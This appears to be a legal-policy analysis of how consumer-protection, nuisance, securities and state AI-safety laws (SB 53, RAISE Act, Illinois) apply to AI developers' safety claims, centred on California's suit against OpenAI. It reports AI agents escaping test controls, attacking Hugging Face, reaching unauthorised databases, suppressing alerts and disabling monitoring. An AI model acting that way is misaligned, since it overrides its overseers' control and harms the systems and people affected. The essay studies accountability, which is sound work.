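Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute between sellers of grass seed, the Ninth Circuit treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but allowed a claim over the statement that the grass needed 50% less mowing, which a buyer could measure.

Many of the AI industry's safety statements are closer to slogans than to claims that can be checked. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit over ChatGPT's alleged effect on a vulnerable user, quotes Sam Altman's response when a departing safety researcher criticised OpenAI's safety culture: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." It would be very hard to prove that statement false. A claim such as "We monitor every experimental model continuously" could be checked against logs and staff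 accounts. xAI's numerical limit on the MASK honesty test was even more specific.

A vague claim can become misleading when it gives an impression that contradicts facts the company knows. A developer that calls its safeguards "robust" is expressing an opinion, but a reader may reasonably infer that it has some basis for saying so. If its engineers had just reported that the safeguards failed in most trials, a court could treat "robust" as a half-truth.

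A developer might also argue that the First Amendment protects its safety statements as contributions to a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument. Critics had accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents, and Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the UCL. By four votes to three, the court held that Nike's statements could be commercial speech, which gets no constitutional protection if it is false or misleading. The court reasoned that Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to an intended audience that included customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million,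 so no court decided whether its statements were false.

A blog post about how a developer tests its models fits this description well. The post needn't advertise a product, since Nike's letters didn't. An executive's opinion that Congress should regulate AI, or that AI will transform medicine, would be much better protected. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of statement, and a court would have to separate them.

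### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial company in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. The case is the most important test so far of whether a developer's safety assurances can count as deception. The statements below about OpenAI's conduct are allegations unless OpenAI has acknowledged them.

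The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development. According to the state, OpenAI claimed to monitor its models robustly, to test them in environments secure enough to stop them from escaping and causing damage, and to keep its experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI instead deliberately omitted or removed protections that it builds into its released models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

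The statements at issue in California's suit against OpenAI are mostly about what the company was already doing, so the state can avoid having to prove that a promise about the future was false when OpenAI made it. The outcome will depend heavily on the exact words. If OpenAI said something equivalent to "constant oversight", that is a factual claim, but a general assurance that it takes security seriously would probably be puffery. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A judge may have to decide whether a reasonable person who reads about robust monitoring would expect more than that.

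California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. Breaking an internal policy isn't deceptive by itself, because the public can't be misled by a document it has never seen. The breach matters to a deception claim if OpenAI told people that it followed such policies, or if it knew of the breach while it continued to praise its safeguards. The breach may also help show that the testing was unfair.

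Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Leaving out the others would not always be deceptive. OpenAI told a half-truth if it presented the 27 as a full account, but it has a better defence if it described them as examples or used a narrower definition of an incident than the one behind the larger figure.

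An ordinary claimant would have struggled to learn the larger number before suing. Bonta could demand answers before suing because he had opened an investigation, which he announced in September, and he served a subpoena on 30 September. He still complains that OpenAI sent only public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure helps the state show that the monitoring was weak, but it also helps OpenAI show that it doesn't hide bad news.

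SB 53's role is less clear. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, the nuisance provision, which suggests that California has not brought a separate SB 53 claim. The press accounts by Boone and Xinhua don't mention the statute either. But SB 53 prohibits some false statements about catastrophic risk, so it could still be part of the UCL claim under the unlawful prong, and a caption doesn't have to list every law a plaintiff borrows that way.

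#### The nuisance claim

The second claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Public officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to stop it or clean it up, which lawyers call abatement. California argues that anyone who depends on a computer or the internet could be at risk from OpenAI's experiments. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's concerns include attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from those experiments.

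California courts have allowed nuisance claims against companies for products already in people's homes. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for the danger from lead paint because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. They settled in 2019 for $305 million. But courts elsewhere have resisted such claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law should not be used to regulate products.

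OpenAI can argue that the July attack harmed a private company, not a right shared by the public. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious but does not affect the public as a power cut would. California would presumably answer that the attack was one of many. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding health information, public reference websites and OpenAI's own critical systems. A court can order a company to stop creating a danger before the worst happens, though it will want evidence that the harm is likely.

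#### What OpenAI stands to lose

California wants orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the violations. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the caption doesn't list them and the UCL doesn't provide for them.

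The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations, and California judges have a lot of discretion over that. If the court counted the 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. In a case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court in 2022 upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. The trial judge had counted individual brochures and other communications, reaching roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. OpenAI's statements about its research environment probably reached fewer buyers than its advertisements for ChatGPT, and the state will need evidence of who saw those statements.

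An injunction could burden OpenAI more than the penalties. Unlike a fine, an order to prove that a test environment is secure before each experiment would slow its research. Judges may hesitate to supervise such technical work, but they can appoint an outside monitor to do it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The argument that other labs face the same challenge may help against the nuisance and unfairness claims, where a court is likely to consider what was reasonable. It does little against the deception claim, because other developers' poor monitoring wouldn't make OpenAI's statements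 about its own monitoring true. A judge could decide that the new safeguards make an injunction unnecessary, but they don't change what OpenAI told the public before July.

### Florida and the nonprofits

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, on 1 June 2026, mainly over ChatGPT's effect on its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and other state law, and expressly disclaims any federal claim. It names Altman as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed or approved the conduct. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times the figure in California, along with damages, surrender of profits and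 an injunction.

Florida's deception case has an advantage over California's because OpenAI aimed the disputed statements at the people who use the product. The state alleges that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and promoted it for managing health care, without disclosing in its advertisements that ChatGPT can invent information. Parents would obviously care whether the first claim is true. Some of Florida's other examples are weaker. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" sounds like puffery, and so does Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket. The state also cites research in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, but that research covered several companies' products. OpenAI can also point to the warning in ChatGPT that it makes mistakes. A court would have to decide whether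 users notice that warning and whether it corrects the impression the advertisements gave.

According to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, the state also alleges that OpenAI spent 1% to 2% of its computing power on safety after promising 20%. This would be a more definite claim than most of the others. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to one research programme over four years. The two percentages are comparable only if they are shares of the same computing power over the same period, so the wording of the promise would matter.

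Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT when California filed. After the July attack, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used the UCL for a far more ambitious purpose. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Platkin LLP, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. The nonprofits seek only an injunction, not money, and argue that the companies must be stopped because they can't reliably control what they are building.

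The nonprofits rely on the companies' warnings, whereas California attacks OpenAI's assurances. The nonprofits cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These warnings are hard to use in a deception claim because the plaintiffs think they are true. They are more useful for showing that the companies knew about the danger and went ahead, which could make their conduct unfair.

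Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property as a result of the practice, a requirement that voters imposed on private plaintiffs through Proposition 64 in 2004. Kasky, who had sued Nike on behalf of the general public without claiming any loss of his own, could not bring his case today. Customers can meet the requirement easily. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A business that paid for a model because of a false claim about its safety tests could use the same argument, but someone who fears a catastrophe and has bought nothing could not.

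Organisations may also be able to count resources they diverted to counter a threat to their existing mission as lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held this in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy that the association considered unlawful. The cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group, might show that it took staff off other work to respond to the AI incidents. A group founded to campaign on AI may find it harder to say what else it would have done with the money. Even if a court accepts that the nonprofits have standing, they must still persuade it to halt some of the world's largest research programmes under a general statute about business practices.

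### Investors as enforcers

US securities law gives investors separate rights by prohibiting companies from misleading people who buy or sell their shares. The main provision is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission issued in 1942. A private plaintiff must show a false or misleading statement of material fact, made knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and a financial loss that it caused. In a large public market, investors don't have to prove that they read the statement, because courts presume that the share price reflected it. An investor who never read a company's safety framework could therefore still sue over a false statement in it.

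A company can face a deception claim over a safety statement made outside its financial filings. When the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over a major hack, a federal judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed a claim over a security statement on the company's website to proceed. The statement, written for customers, described specific password and access controls that the SEC alleged were badly deficient. The judge treated more general praise of the company's security as puffery. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so the allegations never went to trial.

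Investors are less likely to win when they sue over statements of aspiration. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled its shareholders by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then violated. The court held that such a code expresses how a company hopes its people will behave and doesn't guarantee that they will. Developers would say the same of their safety frameworks, and they would be right about many passages, but "we completed the tests described in our framework before release" is a statement of fact.

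The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. The rule that protects many forecasts accompanied by proper warnings doesn't apply to initial public offerings either. Anthropic has filed for one, so it has a strong reason to describe its safety work carefully. The nonprofits quote its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, which warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Such a warning protects Anthropic against claims by investors, but the nonprofits are now using it as evidence against the company.

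A warning can also mislead if it leaves out that the problem has already occurred. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, because its filings had referred to earlier warnings about security risks without revealing that it had already found a serious privacy flaw in its Google+ network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed developer would face a similar claim if it warned that its agents "could" escape when dozens already had.

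Securities law gives the public only limited protection, however, because it compensates investors for a fall in the value of their shares. If a developer skips a promised test and beats its rivals to market, and its share price then rises, its investors have no loss to recover, even if skipping the test put the public at risk.

### Would companies just promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking a safety promise but not for refusing to make one, its lawyers will tell it to say as little as possible. Vague frameworks would then replace precise ones, and outsiders would know less about the risks. This objection is serious, especially because neither California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) nor Section 5 of the FTC Act requires an intent to deceive. A developer could be liable for falsely saying its test environment was secure, even if it honestly believed the claim.

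Nike's behaviour offers some evidence that the risk of being sued discourages companies from speaking publicly about their conduct. While Kasky's suit was pending, Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report and blamed the case. It resumed in 2005 with a report that named more than 700 of the factories that made its products, a level of detail it had once resisted. But by then the suit was over and Proposition 64 had removed the threat of similar suits, so Nike's return to openness doesn't show that companies will keep talking while the legal risk remains.

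A penalty for false safety claims falls hardest on promises that companies are unlikely to keep. Suppose a safety claim would bring a developer $5 million in extra sales, and a false one would cost it $20 million on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. A careful developer that expects its claim to prove false one time in 20 faces an expected cost of $1 million and will make the claim. A careless one that expects its claim to prove false six times in ten faces an expected cost of $12 million and will not. Customers can then learn something from whether a developer makes the claim, which they couldn't do without the penalty because both developers would make it.

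This works less well for the most severe risks. Even a careful developer may have little idea how often its safeguards will fail, and a promise to stop training a dangerous model may bring it few extra sales. If the benefit were only $500,000, the careful developer in the example would also make no claim. Deception law is therefore more likely to preserve claims that customers pay for, such as claims about a medical chatbot's reliability, than promises that mainly protect people other than the customers.

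Developers can also reduce their legal exposure by making their safety claims more accurate instead of less informative. "We isolate experimental models from the internet, and they have bypassed those controls before" gives the public more information than "our test environment is secure" and is harder to challenge as deceptive. Regulators can encourage this by reserving their harshest penalties for companies that knew a statement was false or left it in place after learning the truth.

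None of that helps if a company chooses to publish nothing. Legislators can prevent this by requiring disclosure, as California did for online privacy policies in 2003 and for large AI developers' safety frameworks in SB 53.

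## What changes when a statute requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state can seek a civil penalty without having to show that anyone accepted the framework as an offer, bought anything because of it or suffered any harm.

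The US has regulated seafood in a similar way since 1997, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring processors to write plans that identify the hazards in their own production and set limits, such as a maximum storage temperature. A processor that doesn't carry out its plan can't lawfully sell the fish. This approach suits industries in which companies understand the dangers better than their regulator does. But SB 53 creates no inspectors like the FDA's, and it has no equivalent to the requirement that fish be safe whatever the plan says.

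*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why California chose this design. Rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore leaves the design of safeguards to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies information to check them with.

### What SB 53 requires

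Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A safety framework is required only of "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

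The framework has to address catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A promise about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health would normally fall outside the Act.

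A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards based on the results of its assessments
- reviewing those safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
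- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. A developer that seldom uses outside assessors can say so and still comply. But it can't promise an outside assessment and then skip it, because the Act requires it to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework.

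SB 53 also bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which makes it more lenient than the UCL. But it plainly covers subjects that few customers care about, such as how a developer isolates its experimental models.

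Developers can still weaken their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the developer in the meantime. A company could loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that would have broken the old rule, and publish the change on 30 June. The attorney general would argue that a developer has to follow the framework on its website, but no court has settled the question.

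#### Proof and penalties

SB 53 makes a breach easier to discover than under a voluntary policy. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security but must keep the full versions for five years.

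Employees who work on these risks can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and they can sue if the company retaliates. These reports may be the state's best source of information about violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will therefore depend on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions.

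Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The Act doesn't say how to count violations. If releasing a model without a promised safeguard counts as a single violation, the penalty gives a developer that would lose $500 million by delaying the model no financial reason to wait, even if it is certain to be caught. The company may worry more about an investigation and the publicity around it.

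SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under the Act. The Act also doesn't mention court orders to make a developer follow its framework. The attorney general could try to fill both gaps through the ban on unlawful practices in California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties and injunctions.

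A customer who lost money because of a breach might try the same route. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their equivalent laws, but California's SB 53 has no comparable disclaimer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. SB 53 also preserves remedies under existing law. A developer would argue that the legislature gave the attorney general sole power to enforce the Act, but the word "only" in the Act applies to suits for the civil penalty. The customer has an arguable case, although proving that the breach caused the loss would be hard.

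### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the new law because it lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

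The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each dangerous capability, the table gives a threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The safeguards listed for that level include, "for large-scale internal deployment", protection against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

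The Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards for any model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI relies on the framework's column about risk, which describes models escaping OpenAI's controls only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both capabilities.

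The Midas Project's reading fits the words better, but OpenAI's is arguable. The heading of the table's last column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives OpenAI's reading some support. It suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, and a model without long-range autonomy may not pose this one. But the safeguard already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added another. The framework also provides separately for a report on misalignment safeguards under long-range autonomy, so the disputed line would add fairly little on OpenAI's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent summary of the framework, says the line "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for any High model in large-scale internal use.

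If the Midas Project interprets the wording correctly, the rest of the case looks easy for an investigator to prove, even without a whistleblower. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that it reviewed the model's internal activity only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

If OpenAI is right, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it didn't, citing indirect tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but conceded that it had no robust test for this capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy, because the centre's experts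 were using the model and OpenAI's definition excludes human direction. But OpenAI was inconsistent in treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, while treating it as lacking long-range autonomy without a reliable test for that either.

No court has said how to interpret an ambiguous framework under SB 53. Judges may read an unclear contract against its drafter, but they are more reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, because people should know in advance what the law forbids. That argument is weaker for a developer that wrote the rule itself. The good-faith exemption wouldn't help OpenAI either, because it covers statements, not the duty to follow the framework. An honest misreading could still be a violation, though probably a less severe one.

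#### What happened next

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced an SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's defence looked weaker by then because the models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean…*). OpenAI said it was conducting a review with outside advisers. Nolan overlooks SB 53 in describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement.

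When California subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack in September, the state said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But the state's November lawsuit doesn't appear to include a separate SB 53 claim.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules fit the attack badly. They mainly cover deaths, injuries and harm on a catastrophic scale. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB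 53, considers the gap a mistake. But developers must follow their frameworks whether or not an incident is reportable, so OpenAI could still have violated the Act if it broke its own rules on internal use.

In a similar case now, OpenAI could also argue that the law obliges it to follow only its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which is less demanding than its Preparedness Framework. The state's best answer is that the Act defines a framework as any set of documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which covers the Preparedness Framework whatever OpenAI calls it. If a court disagreed, any developer could make its ambitious promises unenforceable under the Act by putting them in a voluntary document and committing to little in the one it writes for the state.

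### Can a law require a better framework?

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because OpenAI had made a fairly specific commitment. A promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" to dangerous models would have given the Midas Project no basis for a complaint. SB 53 therefore gives developers the same reason to promise less as deception law does. ARI argues that a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. This slightly overstates the problem, since a document with no protocols for managing risk arguably isn't a framework, but a few vague protocols would probably be enough to comply.

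Legislators can respond by setting minimum standards, as New York originally planned to do in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have broken the law while fully following its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the bill with rules modelled on SB 53, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

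Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, keeps California's approach to content but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

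| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit rules on 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
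| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Private lawsuits under the Act | Only by employees over retaliation; no express bar on others | Expressly barred | Expressly barred |

An auditor at OpenAI in February 2026 would have had to choose between the two readings of the disputed clause and could have checked which safeguards the company was using internally. That would have been more useful than an argument between OpenAI and a watchdog with no access. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An audit of compliance also can't strengthen a weak promise, so a developer that promises almost nothing should pass easily, although the auditor's recommendations might embarrass it.

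California considered similar measures. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Legislators also removed a power for the attorney general to make rules under the Act, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in FPF's *California's SB 53*. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the Act's main definitions each year, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. (SB 813, a separate California measure, deals with state designation of private verifiers.)

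#### The EU's more detailed code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" whether or not they have promised to. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet these duties.

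Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaching it doesn't automatically breach the Act. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission focuses on whether the signatory is keeping the Code's commitments. The Commission may also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their measures compare with the Code's, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

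Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, explain which safeguards they expect to need at each tier, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. This margin is relevant to GPT-5.3-Codex because a developer without a robust test for autonomy would have to explain why it was safe to assume that the model lacked that capability. The Code reduces signatories' discretion but still lets them choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

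The EU can also impose much heavier penalties. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, too late to act on GPT-5.3-Codex when it came out. Its AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate models. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which might change its decision about a release.

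#### What a minimum should contain

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The history of OpenAI's tests supports this. The company replaced or expanded its cybersecurity tests several times between April 2025 and February 2026 as its models improved, so a statute that named the 2025 tests would soon have been out of date.

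A legislature can avoid that problem by regulating the form of a commitment and leaving the technical details to the developer. It could require every threshold to come with a test, a named decision-maker and a stated consequence. It could also require a developer that can't reliably test for a dangerous capability to assume that the model has it. That last rule would have decided the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute on either reading of the clause, and the legislature wouldn't have needed to know anything about coding models. The rule would also make developers pay for safeguards that some models don't need, so it makes most sense for the capabilities that could do the most damage.

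OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Applying the new duties only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold would partly address this concern.

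### Could federal law override these statutes?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called pre-emption. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that pre-empted the three state acts.

President Trump has tried to discourage state regulation by other means. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would need to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2026 WSGR Data Advisor reported that the federal government had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and suggested that Illinois's law might be more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audit requirement.

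Congress is the greater threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably cover SB 53's framework duty. General business laws such as the UCL are more likely to survive because they don't target AI.

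Pre-emption wouldn't necessarily free developers from their commitments. The House draft would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would go further, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could bind even a developer that had promised very little, so it might protect the public better than SB 53 does. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, the Act's weaknesses would apply nationwide. ARI warns that they would also be harder to fix, because Congress updates its laws far more slowly than California does.

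There is little time to pass either draft, because any bill that Congress hasn't passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

### Free speech and trade secrets

Developers could also challenge the disclosure rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. A model's release date clearly qualifies, but a developer might argue that an assessment of whether its model could help cause a catastrophe is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

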